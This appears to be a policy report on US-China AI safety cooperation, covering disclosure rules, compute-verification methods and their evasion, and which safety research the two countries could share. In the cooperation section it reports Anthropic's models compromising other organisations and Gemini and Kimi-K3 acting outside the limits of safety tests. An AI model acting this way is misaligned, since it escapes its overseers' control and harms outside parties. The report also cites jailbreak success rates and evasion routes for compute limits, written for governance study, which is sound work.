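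AI companies may now be audited under voluntary commitments. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that six American companies signed safety commitments with the White House on 29 September 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that control standards and board reviews are due in January. Beijing would learn little from the audits unless someone published the results.

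### What China publishes

China's main AI rules require companies to file information with the government. Under measures in force since August 2023, companies must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms if they offer the public generative AI services that can influence opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, publishes lists of registered services but not the full test results.

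Those tests also mostly cover content. A 2024 technical standard asks providers to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including subversion of the state, discrimination and commercial violations. A model that is very good at hacking could still pass. The filing rules therefore give Washington little information about the dangers Bessent wants to discuss.

Chinese safety frameworks cover more of those dangers. The second version of the national AI Safety Governance Framework, issued in September 2025, discusses loss of control, but it is guidance and does not require companies to publish anything. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework with thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the laboratory reported tests of several models. Chinese companies have generally published less about such tests than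 leading American companies have.

Chinese companies have released more of their best models for download than American companies have. Open weights let outsiders test a model without trusting its developer. Americans can check a company's claims about an open Chinese model by running it, but Chinese officials can't check American system cards this way because the leading American models aren't available for download.

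Open weights don't show what data the developer used, what safety tests it ran or whether it has a stronger unreleased model. Yet they reveal far more than a rival needs for reassurance, and criminals can download them too. If Beijing restricted access to its most advanced models, as the House committees say it has considered, the risk of criminal use would shrink, but Americans would lose their best source of information about Chinese capabilities.

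Both countries could share more information about AI incidents. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by mostly Chinese contributors, assessed public information from 24 countries up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30 percent of them, or at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The report also found clear gaps in sharing risk information across borders. It did not cover military AI, the area where governments publish least.

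### Models in use before their release

The largest gap in both countries concerns models that companies use internally but have not released. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it. Delaney and colleagues explain that internal models may be more capable than public ones, may lack the usual safeguards, and often have access to sensitive company systems. Companies may also delay releasing models that speed up AI research, because competitors would benefit.

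SB 53 covers these models only partly. It requires a public report when a company "deploys" a model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. For internal use, large developers instead send California's emergency services office a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. A model like Mythos Preview could be used internally for six weeks between two quarterly summaries. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) also points out that the line between exempt research and regulated deployment is unclear, so companies may avoid duties for systems they already rely on.

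The Chinese measures have a similar gap because they exclude systems that a company develops or uses but does not offer to the public in mainland China. Neither government can therefore judge the other's position from released models alone. Washington might conclude that the race is close because two released models have nearly equal scores, even though one laboratory is privately using a much stronger model. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' terms, the two countries may think capabilities are public when the most important ones are still private.

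Outside evaluators can narrow this gap without making everything public. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that a company's report is hard to confirm without access to its internal models and the systems around them. It also describes a recent exception, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an American evaluation organisation, access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment.

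Coe and Vaynman see third-party monitors as one way to ease the trade-off between transparency and security, but only if both sides trust the monitor to report cheating and keep other secrets. An American or Chinese organisation would have difficulty earning that trust from the rival government.

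## How claims about AI development could be checked

Suppose China promises that none of its laboratories will train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It could break the promise by lying about the work of a known data centre, or by using one that the United States does not know about. Verification has to detect both kinds of violation, even though neither government trusts the other's documents, companies or equipment.

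Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, break the problem into four questions:

- Did the declared computing happen as declared?
- Did the resulting models, data and code follow the rules?
- Did the known data centres do anything else?
- Are there hidden data centres, or hidden chips spread over many places?

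A side that wants to cheat will choose the kind of violation the other side is least able to detect. If inspectors would catch 95 percent of violations at known sites but only 20 percent at hidden ones, the cheating side would use a hidden site, and the inspectors' chance of catching it would be about 20 percent.

Most proposals start by tracking AI chips, because advanced chips come from very few factories and are bulky in large numbers. Tracking models or electricity would be less reliable, since a finished model fits on a few hard drives and electricity has many other uses.

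### How much a site can compute

An H100, the Nvidia chip that researchers commonly use as a unit, performs about 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40 percent of that. A site with 100,000 of them then does

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second

which is about 3.5 × 10^24 a day. It reaches 10^26 in about 29 days.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that 10,000 such chips draw about 10 megawatts (MW). The larger site would therefore need about 100 MW, roughly what 80,000 American homes use on average.

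| H100-type chips | Power | Time to reach 10^26 operations | Can satellites find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 29 days | Yes, unless the owner hides it very well |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 9½ months | Usually, if the owner isn't hiding it |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 8 years | Seldom |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 79 years | No |

A lower limit on training compute means that smaller sites have to be checked. The strictest proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations. A site with 1,000 chips could reach that in 29 days while using about as much power as a hospital. Two other proposals set the limit at 10^27, which the 100,000-chip site would need more than nine months to reach. The higher limit is far easier to check but permits much more powerful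 models.

### Satellites and power data

Satellites can photograph a data centre without anyone's permission, and its cooling equipment usually makes it recognisable. A site with 10,000 chips needs large water-cooled equipment that few other buildings of its size have. At 1,000 chips, the coolers look much like those of an ordinary commercial building, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellite images can reliably reveal data centres only above about 10 MW. That figure comes from a single analysis of public data, so intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

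Hiding a 100 MW site would be difficult but possible. A government could put it inside an aluminium smelter, which may already use several hundred megawatts and give off a lot of heat. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether heat, sound or cameras would reveal an underwater site. Baker and colleagues point out that few companies know how to build underwater, and that a government that hired one would increase the number of people who could reveal the site.

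Electricity records can narrow the search for data centres. One 2023 estimate put the number above 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, few enough to examine one by one. There were 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, and millions of other businesses use similar amounts of power. The records are reliable only if the electricity company is honest, and state-owned companies run most of China's grid.

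Satellite images and power records are both available today and expose few new secrets, although detailed power records would show a rival how busy each data center is. Satellite images don't show what a data center's chips are computing, and Baker and colleagues treat them only as a supplement to their six layers of verification.

### Records of chip sales

The supply chain for AI chips depends on unusually few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Governments could track each new chip from the factory to the data centre.

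Chips already in use are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research organisation Epoch AI, which matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributed 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the others, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. A million chips working together would pass 10^26 operations in three days, but they would need a gigawatt of power, so anyone hiding them would have to spread them out.

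Sales records show who bought AI chips but miss smuggling, resale and secret domestic production. Spot checks can detect some of this. If 1 percent of the 100,000 chips a company has declared are missing, an inspector who tries to locate 300 chosen at random has a 95 percent chance of finding that at least one is missing.

The two governments have no shared register of AI chips, though manufacturers hold many of the records needed to build one. A complete register would reveal each country's total computing power and show which chips had entered China in violation of American export controls. That would help Washington close smuggling routes, which gives Beijing a strong reason to refuse. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests testing tracking methods by using them to enforce export controls, where they would be useful even without an agreement.

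### Whistleblowers and interviews

Large AI projects need many people. Baker and colleagues count 287 contributors in the technical report on OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 in Google's report on Gemini. If 200 people know about a violation and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87 percent. That chance falls to 18 percent if the violator confines the secret to 20 people, or if all 200 know but careful vetting has made each of them ten times less likely to report it.

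Staff can reveal any kind of violation, including a hidden site or a faked test. They may also reveal one by accident in interviews if their accounts don't match. But they could reveal everything else they know too, so the governments would have to agree on a narrow list of questions. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see some of their employer's declarations in confidence and meet the verifiers regularly in person, so that the employer can't simply keep employees and verifiers apart.

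Companies and regulators already run whistleblower programmes, and inspectors have long interviewed staff at nuclear sites. Either method could be used for US-China verification without new technology, but a Chinese engineer who reported to Americans would probably risk prosecution for spying. Both methods are also becoming less effective because AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so fewer people need to know what a project is for.

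### Inspection of data centres

Inspectors inside a data centre can count chips, compare serial numbers with sales records and look for rooms that are not on the plans. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready to use, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. If there were 1,000 sites above 10 MW and each team could inspect one a week, 20 teams could visit every site about once a year.

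Yearly inspections of a data center would miss most of the relevant activity, because the chips keep no visible record of past work and a training run can start after the inspectors leave and finish before they return. Cameras and seals would show whether anyone had moved the chips between visits, but not what the chips had been used for. Inspectors would meanwhile learn how the operator lays out, cools and guards the site.

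Inspections work best for checking that machines are off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the fallback when every other method leaves doubt, because an operator can cut power to a whole site from one point and inspectors can confirm that it stays off. The United States and China do not currently inspect each other's AI data centres.

### Devices that report what chips have computed

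The most intrusive methods record the computing itself. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a Google DeepMind language model, set out an early and influential design. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model held in their memory. Developers would keep enough records to prove which training run had produced it, and governments would track chips so that nobody could gather a large number in secret. Later designs take the same approach but depend less on the chips reporting accurately. Baker and colleagues describe three.

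Security features inside an AI chip can allow it to run only approved firmware and can sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a result. This method gives the clearest view of what the chip ran, and Nvidia and Huawei already have or have announced some of the necessary features. But security researchers have repeatedly broken such features in other chips. The United States and China would also each have to trust chips that the other might have designed, and Chinese officials already worry about hidden access in Nvidia's H200.

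**Network taps** are separate devices that copy a sample of the data passing between chips, which analysts compare with the declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would log all the traffic entering and leaving a cluster. Taps can't read encrypted data without the keys, and manufacturers would have to redesign the hardware around the chips for taps to capture every exchange between them.

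Physical sensors can measure power use or heat, and analysts can then check whether the declared work accounts for all of it. Baker and colleagues considered these methods unfinished in 2025. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) is one of the most concrete advances since. Kimpson clipped a sensor around a chip's power supply and trained a program to recognize the readings when the chip was idle or answering questions. The program then detected all 188 attempts to hide training between periods of permitted work, typically within three seconds.

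The program also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. However, one alarm is too few to establish the true rate, and inspectors could ignore isolated alarms because real training occupies thousands of chips at once. The reference recording is a more serious weakness. If the operator secretly trains a model while the program is learning what permitted work looks like, the program can miss later training without any sign of a problem.

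All three methods bring verifiers close to a laboratory's most valuable secrets, including the model itself. One solution is a small computing centre, guarded by both sides, where computers rerun random pieces of the declared training and check that the results match. The inspecting government supplies the computers, so it can trust the results. The inspected government controls every cable and person leaving the room, so little more than "pass" or "fail" gets out.

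Cryptography may eventually make some of this unnecessary. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system in which a company commits to one model and then proves mathematically that a given answer came from it. This could show that the model in use is the one that passed a safety test, but not that the company's other chips were idle.

Small working pilots exist. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the company is testing network taps and reruns of declared work on one rack of H200 chips. Lucid Computing is letting a government-funded team attack its equipment and publish the results, including the failures. Both companies hope to supply this technology, so the attackers' reports will be better evidence than the companies' own descriptions.

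### Where counting compute fails

A limit on training operations can become ineffective even if every operation is counted correctly, because algorithms improve and the same ability takes less computing each year. If the requirement halved annually, a model that once took 10^26 operations would take 1.25 × 10^25 after three years, and a 10,000-chip site could train it in 36 days instead of nine and a half months. The governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and each cut would cover smaller sites that are harder to find. Baker and colleagues doubt that anyone can hold back a given capability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced models and gain time to prepare defences before the same abilities spread.

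Developers can also divide a training run among many sites. A hundred sites with 1,000 chips each have the same total power as the large site in the example, and each is too small for satellites to pick out. If slow connections reduced their speed by 30 percent, they would still reach 10^26 operations in 41 days. Chip records and whistleblowers remain useful because the project still needs 100,000 chips and people to run them.

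Reinforcement learning makes it unclear what counts as training. A model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to favour what worked. Most of the computing can go into producing the attempts, which is inference, the same process used to answer customers. A developer might use 5 × 10^25 operations on initial training and 8 × 10^25 on attempts, then declare only the first figure and claim to be under a limit of 10^26. The rule has to specify whether attempts count, and those monitoring compliance have to be able to distinguish attempts from ordinary use.

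A popular proposal would let monitored chips run approved models but not train any. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, accepts that such a rule could support a pause but warns against relying on it alone. Checking that training stays within agreed limits is harder, but it would let some training continue.

Models can also become more useful after training ends. A developer can let a model work longer on each problem or run thousands of copies as researchers, and a limit on training would cover neither. Lifland (2026) therefore proposes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that companies report how they divide all their computing power among AI research, safety research and outside customers, and that independent auditors check the figures.

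Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, work out how such audits could resist cheating. They think a basic version would fail against serious attempts to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. In their example, a company cuts the share of computing power it uses to make models more capable from 66 to 20 percent. Audits with a 6 percent error could confirm a cut that large, but they could not rule out a single forbidden run. If a company had a million H100-type chips, 6 percent of them could reach 10^26 operations in 48 days.

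### Time and money

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres "within a few years" if they made a serious effort. Governments have hardly begun such an effort. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for one leading type of verification device in 2024, and expected another $2–10 million for related hardware in 2025. A workshop on the subject in May 2026 drew just over 100 researchers and engineers, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

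Installation would cost far more than research. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At that price, replacing all 20.2 million advanced chips would cost about $600 billion. Owners will replace most of these chips within several years anyway, so a rule that applied only to new chips would be much cheaper but slower. External sensors avoid this trade-off between cost and speed. If one cost $100 to make and install, fitting every chip would cost about $2 billion.

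The two governments may take longer to trust the equipment than to build it, since neither would accept a device that the other had designed alone. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of American, Chinese and other researchers, call for research that both sides can trust and note that some of the available methods are more developed than others. Baker and colleagues suggest using identical devices with openly published designs and letting each side take apart a random sample.

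### What each country could check alone

Rudd thought that each government could check the other with its own national systems. Baker and colleagues include national intelligence, such as spies and intercepted messages, among their six layers and say that it "may be feasible unilaterally", but they call its effectiveness unclear. A government that learns of a violation from a spy may also be unable to share the evidence without exposing the spy. Hacking into a laboratory to check its compliance also looks the same as hacking in to steal its models.

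Whether Rudd's approach can work depends on the promise.

| Promise | Are national means enough? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| To shut down all data centres above 100 MW | Mostly | Idle sites give off little heat, and large replacements are hard to hide |
| Not to publish the weights of a dangerous model | Yes | Anyone can see a public download, though not a secret transfer |
| To keep every training run below 10^26 operations | No | Satellites can find the site but not tell what it is computing |
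| To test models for dangerous abilities before using them | No | The evidence is inside the laboratory |
| To keep people in control of nuclear decisions | No | A change in software leaves nothing to photograph |

The promises that a country can check by national means are either very drastic or very narrow. Most of what Bessent and He have discussed, such as testing models before release, falls between the two, so checking it would require the other side's cooperation.

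The United States and China could check more through national means by adapting an approach from Cold War arms control. The first American and Soviet limits on long-range missiles, in 1972, had no inspections. They covered launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, because satellites could count only the launchers. Both governments also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide their forces from them. The United States and China could similarly agree to declare every data centre above 10 MW and never to disguise one or build it underground. An undeclared data centre of that size would then be a violation whatever its chips were doing, and a satellite photograph could be enough to prove it.

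## Which safety work the two countries can share

Some safety work is useful even if nobody can check what the other country does in return. If Chinese researchers find a better way to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, Americans who learn the method can use it on their own models. But the same knowledge may help a rival build stronger models, so the two governments have to choose carefully which work to share.

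### Three conditions for cooperation

A subject is suitable for selective cooperation if it meets three conditions:

- Both countries gain.
- Little of military or commercial value leaks.
- Either country can stop without losing much.

One Cold War exchange met all three conditions. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) notes that both sides wanted to prevent accidents and that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. The United States also needed nothing in return, so it would have lost little if contact had ended.

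American officials later decided against sharing the same technology with Pakistan. According to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), the officials feared that giving Pakistan better control over its weapons would encourage it to keep them closer to launch, raising the overall risk.

Cooperation on AI that is easy to leave is safer to start, but it will probably break down more often. On the International Space Station, the Russian section has provided much of the thrust and the American section much of the power, and this mutual dependence kept the two countries cooperating there after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. China, by contrast, lost little when it suspended its military dialogue with the United States that same year.

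### How safety research can make models stronger

Safety research and capability research often use the same methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the ones they rated highly. This can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes the model more helpful to customers. RAND points out that the method works just as well for teaching a model Communist Party ideology.

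Safety tests can help a rival too. A developer can turn a test of hacking skill into training material for hacking. Testers also look for prompts that bring out a model's full abilities, and some of these prompts improve ordinary performance. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers have since built the instruction into some of their models.

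Even research meant only to explain how models work has in a few cases led to more efficient designs. RAND notes that such designs are no safer but help developers with limited hardware, including Chinese companies under American export controls.

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, suggests weighing a technique's safety gains against its capability gains. He argues that Americans should probably want even adversaries to adopt a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. Nobody can measure safety that precisely, but the comparison is a reasonable starting point.

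Making a technology safer can lead people to use it more, which was the American worry about Pakistan. Suppose a technique cuts the chance of a serious failure by 25 percent each time an army uses a model. If the army then uses the model 50 percent more often, it will have 12.5 percent more failures than before. The technique reduces total failures only if use grows by less than a third.

Bucknall and colleagues divide the dangers of cooperation into four. It might advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose other national secrets, or give a partner the chance to sabotage shared systems. They consider four areas of work and judge two of them less risky:

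- **Verification research** mostly confirms what a developer has already claimed, so it seldom adds capability. A partner could hide a flaw that lets it fake compliance, but publishing the design and paying outsiders to find flaws would reduce that risk.
- **Shared protocols**, such as safety frameworks and definitions of an incident, mostly write down what both sides already know. The main danger is that a government or company shapes them for its own advantage, as Chinese companies have sometimes done with telecommunications standards.

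Shared infrastructure is riskier because a computing centre for safety research could also train dangerous models. Joint evaluations are also riskier, since they may require access to unreleased models and sensitive prompts. The authors base these judgements on reasoning rather than measurement, and they do not rule out cooperation in either area.

### Five subjects compared

| Subject | What could leak | If one side stops | What the two countries could share |
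|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing methods | Prompts that bring out a model's full abilities | Each keeps its own tests | Test software, scoring rules and ways to avoid errors |
| Biological misuse | Dangerous biological knowledge | Little loss | Laboratory safety rules and harmless stand-in tasks |
| Loss of control | Training methods that also make agents more useful | Little loss | Tests of the systems that monitor agents |
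| AI-enabled crime | Police sources and methods | Some investigations may fail | Scam techniques, fake accounts and payment trails |
| Securing models against theft | Weak points in a laboratory's defences | Little loss if each builds its own system | General standards, but not actual defences |

Preventing biological misuse of AI is the clearest shared gain, since an epidemic that began anywhere could spread to both countries. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), an essay in Foreign Affairs, describes studies in which people of varying expertise try laboratory tasks with and without help from a model. The two countries could discuss how to run such studies safely and which harmless tasks can replace dangerous ones, without sharing the prompts or the dangerous biology.

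Loss of control has become easier to discuss because it has happened to developers in both countries. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* reports that Anthropic's models compromised three other organisations in July 2026, the same month as the attack on Hugging Face. Testers later found that Google's Gemini and Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi-K3 had acted outside the limits of safety tests. Techniques for making agents obey are hard to share because they would help an army as much as a hospital. Bucknall and colleagues see less risk in cooperating on tests of monitoring systems, which watch an agent and raise an alarm.

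Crime is the most familiar subject for the two governments, which have already agreed to fight money laundering through cryptocurrency. Before the May 2026 summit, the US Treasury said it hoped to cooperate on "security and threats from nonstate actors", as Hass and Chan note in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?* Gangs that use AI to imitate a relative's voice can defraud people in either country. But the two governments would need to limit cooperation to a narrow list of crimes, because Beijing also prosecutes people for political speech and could ask for help finding its critics.

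Securing models against theft is the hardest case. Both governments would gain if terrorists could not steal a powerful model, but each may want to steal the other's. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, recommends that the United States prepare to "reverse engineer or steal" AGI technology if China gets it first. Better Chinese security would make that harder. Stronger security also matters little for a model that its developer later publishes for anyone to download, as Chinese companies often do. The two countries could still share general security standards. Bucknall and colleagues cite the example of international cryptography standards, which let countries share a framework while keeping their own systems secret.

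### What American and Chinese documents have in common

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for subjects on which the two countries already think alike. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, company white papers and reports on new models. They left out international declarations because they wanted to see what each country told its own people.

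Researchers fluent in both languages read the documents line by line and sorted 430 passages by the risk or policy discussed. Two authors separately judged how far the countries agreed on each, and settled any differences by discussion. They rated agreement "strong" if most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" if there were important differences, and "weak" if most of the material differed.

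| Agreement | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, experts and officials together |
| Moderate | Fragile performance in unusual conditions; bias; models nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Model evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks |
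| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure to third parties; limits on data or computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

The two countries agree most on ordinary product safety. Their agreement is moderate overall on dangerous capabilities, where a failure could do the most harm. The researchers found fairly strong agreement on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and less on hacking and persuasion. But the Chinese documents mentioned the danger from weapons less often and treated it differently. For example, a Chinese standards committee mentioned AI-made chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 draft but removed the reference from a later one. An institute linked to the Chinese government tested models for information about hazardous chemicals, but classed that information as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. American documents more often addressed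 how much a model would add to what a would-be attacker could already find online.

The study's American material is narrow. The executive branch produced 161 of the 189 American passages, many of them in President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked. The researchers also did not calculate how consistently different readers sorted the passages.

Chinese thinking on AI risk has changed since 2024. The national framework of September 2025 warns that AI could make biological weapons easier to develop and could copy itself beyond human control. Two months earlier, the Shanghai AI Laboratory had tested 18 models in seven risk areas and found biological and chemical risks in most of them. A new comparison would probably show that Chinese views on dangerous capabilities have moved closer to American ones.

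Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that agreement does not show where talks would be most valuable. Two governments can learn little from discussing what both already do. The topics with moderate agreement may be the most useful, since officials in the two countries share a concern but handle it differently. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the governments discuss tests of dangerous capabilities and ways to keep powerful models from non-state groups, and leave commercial product safety to standards bodies.

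### Joint work, parallel work and preparation

The most ambitious design is joint work, in which people from both countries carry out a project together. In 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to give the other that kind of access to unreleased models. Joint work is more practical for verification tools, which each side will trust more if its own engineers helped design them.

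Sheehan proposes a looser arrangement called "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its AI safer for its own reasons, whatever the other did, and the two would exchange warnings and good practices. Each would make the most important decisions itself, and a binding agreement would be helpful but not necessary.

The exchange would also show each government what the other is doing about safety. Without such information, Sheehan argues, leaders will assume that their rival has abandoned safety to win the race. American officials could not rely on a Chinese counterpart's promise to take a danger seriously. But after several hours of technical discussion, they could probably tell whether the Chinese side had studied it, because understanding is harder to fake than good intentions. A government that understands a danger may still decide to accept it.

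Parallel action works best for precautions whose domestic benefits exceed their costs. Suppose a precaution costs a country 6 and prevents expected losses of 4 at home and 4 abroad. Neither country will take it alone, because it would spend 6 to prevent only 4 in losses to itself. If both took it, each would spend 6 and avoid losses of 8. Parallel action would not produce such precautions, but an agreement that each side could check might. Sheehan accepts that parallel action may prove insufficient and would then have to change quickly.

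A third approach is to prepare for cooperation that is not yet possible. In May 2026 RAND published contingency frameworks with five proposed lines of effort. Society Speaks' *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026) describes their premise as "preserving strategic optionality" for future engagement with China, meaning that the United States benefits from keeping the choice open. A serious accident could suddenly make both governments willing to work together, and officials who already knew whom to call and what they could share would lose less time.

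The history of nuclear locks supports preparing early. RAND's 2025 commentary argues that earlier contact between experts helped the United States cooperate with the Soviet Union, while the lack of it made cooperation harder with China and Pakistan. American officials can't prepare alone, because a plan that assumes Chinese experts will take part is of little use if nobody has met them.

The two countries can combine the three designs. They could start with parallel action, let their engineers build verification tools jointly, and keep a plan ready for closer cooperation after an accident.

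### What an exchange of testing practices would require

The exchange of testing practices that Bessent announced in November 2026 should be easier than joint evaluations, because written advice on how to test is closer to a shared protocol.

The talks would need the right participants. According to the essay in Foreign Affairs, the 2024 Geneva talks failed partly because American technical experts faced Chinese diplomats who were more concerned with foreign policy and chip controls. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommend that both delegations to the new talks pair senior officials with technical experts. The obvious American participant is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models. China has no exact counterpart, but it could send researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory or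 Tsinghua University.

American and Chinese testers could both examine a Chinese model that anyone can download, so neither country would have to open a private system. American government testers have already examined DeepSeek's R1-0528. It accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models did, and standard methods of getting around safeguards worked 94 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for similar American models. Chinese testers could repeat these tests. If they got a much lower figure, the two teams could compare how they had scored the answers. Because the methods of attack are already widely known, this would reveal little sensitive information.

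Advice on designing experiments could be equally useful and would reveal even less. Suppose beginners complete a harmless laboratory task 20 percent of the time without AI and 30 percent of the time with it. Testers who put 50 people in each group would have only about a one in five chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. For an 80 percent chance, they would need roughly 290 in each group. A government that relied on the smaller study could easily mistake a dangerous model for a safe one and release it.

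The two sides would also need a written list of what to withhold. The Foreign Affairs essay recommends withholding the exact prompts testers use, the biological knowledge that makes a model dangerous, and any method that needs access to a model's inner workings. American export rules might also restrict exchanges involving companies on the Entity List, such as Zhipu, even if both delegations wanted them.

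Finally, the tests would have to affect what happens to a model. China already requires companies to register and test many public AI services, and the German Marshall Fund reports that the Trump administration reviews new models before release under a nominally voluntary process. Officials could say which results would lead them to delay a release or ask for changes. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep open-source policy out of the talks. That might make agreement easier, but the talks would then not address whether a bad test result should stop a developer from publishing a model's weights, which is an important question for many Chinese models.

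### What unofficial dialogues have changed

Experts have discussed many of these subjects in unofficial Track 2 dialogues. The main ones have different specialities:

- The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading scientists, who publish joint statements. A 2024 statement from Beijing set out red lines for AI, including copying itself without human approval and deceiving regulators. A later meeting in Venice recommended research on verification.
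- The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University hold talks on AI and national security.
- Yale Law School and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences hold a dialogue on law, which Siddiqui and colleagues suggest could cover model registration and limits based on computing power.

Smaller visits add to these contacts. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* describes how three American experts discussed loss of control over AI at conferences in Shanghai and Beijing, then met privately with Chinese researchers, officials and company representatives.

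Particular policies are difficult to trace to these talks. The scientists' statement about AI copying itself came 18 months before China's national framework covered the same danger, so it could have influenced the drafters. But American companies were already testing for this ability, and Chinese companies had read their reports. Similarly, the Brookings and Tsinghua experts had been meeting for about five years when Biden and Xi issued their statement on nuclear weapons, but this does not show that the experts caused it.

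A case from biology shows how foreign scientists can affect Chinese rules. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin babies. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and international bodies urged China to improve its ethical standards. China punished He, outlawed unauthorised editing of inherited genes and set up a national ethics committee. The scandal had also embarrassed Beijing, so foreign advice was probably only part of the reason for China's response.

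China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* finds that research ties have survived the political tension but have had limited effect on policy. China has been the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most American papers in the field have no foreign authors. Some supporters of the scientists' dialogues also have a stake in them. Saad Siddiqui, a lead author on both the document comparison and the study of shareable research, works at the Safe AI Forum, which organises the dialogues. An outside evaluation would be more convincing, though his affiliation does not make the findings wrong.

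### Whether talks help China catch up

Bessent told CNBC in May 2026 that the United States could hold AI talks with China because "we are in the lead" (CNBC 2026). Critics see the lead as a reason for caution, since the leading country has more to give away. RAND warns that even a few months' advantage could matter if AI progress becomes much faster.

Few of these critics reject all contact. CNAS wants diplomatic channels with China on AI but opposes providing American resources or technology that would aid Chinese development. In the Heritage Foundation paper *The Trump–Xi Summit*, Harding and Smith (2026) accept limited cooperation that serves American interests but oppose any outcome that strengthens China's strategic position. Applied strictly, that rule would exclude almost all technical help, because making a Chinese model more reliable also makes it more useful.

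One reply is that Chinese researchers would discover most of the same techniques anyway. If a technique would take them six months to find, sharing it now gives Americans six months of protection from less safe Chinese models. China also gets the small gain in capability six months early. Both effects are temporary, so sharing makes sense when a technique improves safety a lot and capability only a little, as in Sheehan's example.

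Americans could also learn from China. All three of China's AI regulations in force in early 2025 required some form of incident reporting, and its officials have several years' experience registering models and labelling AI-generated content. Sheehan thinks much of China's system conflicts with American values, but some of its technical methods are worth borrowing.

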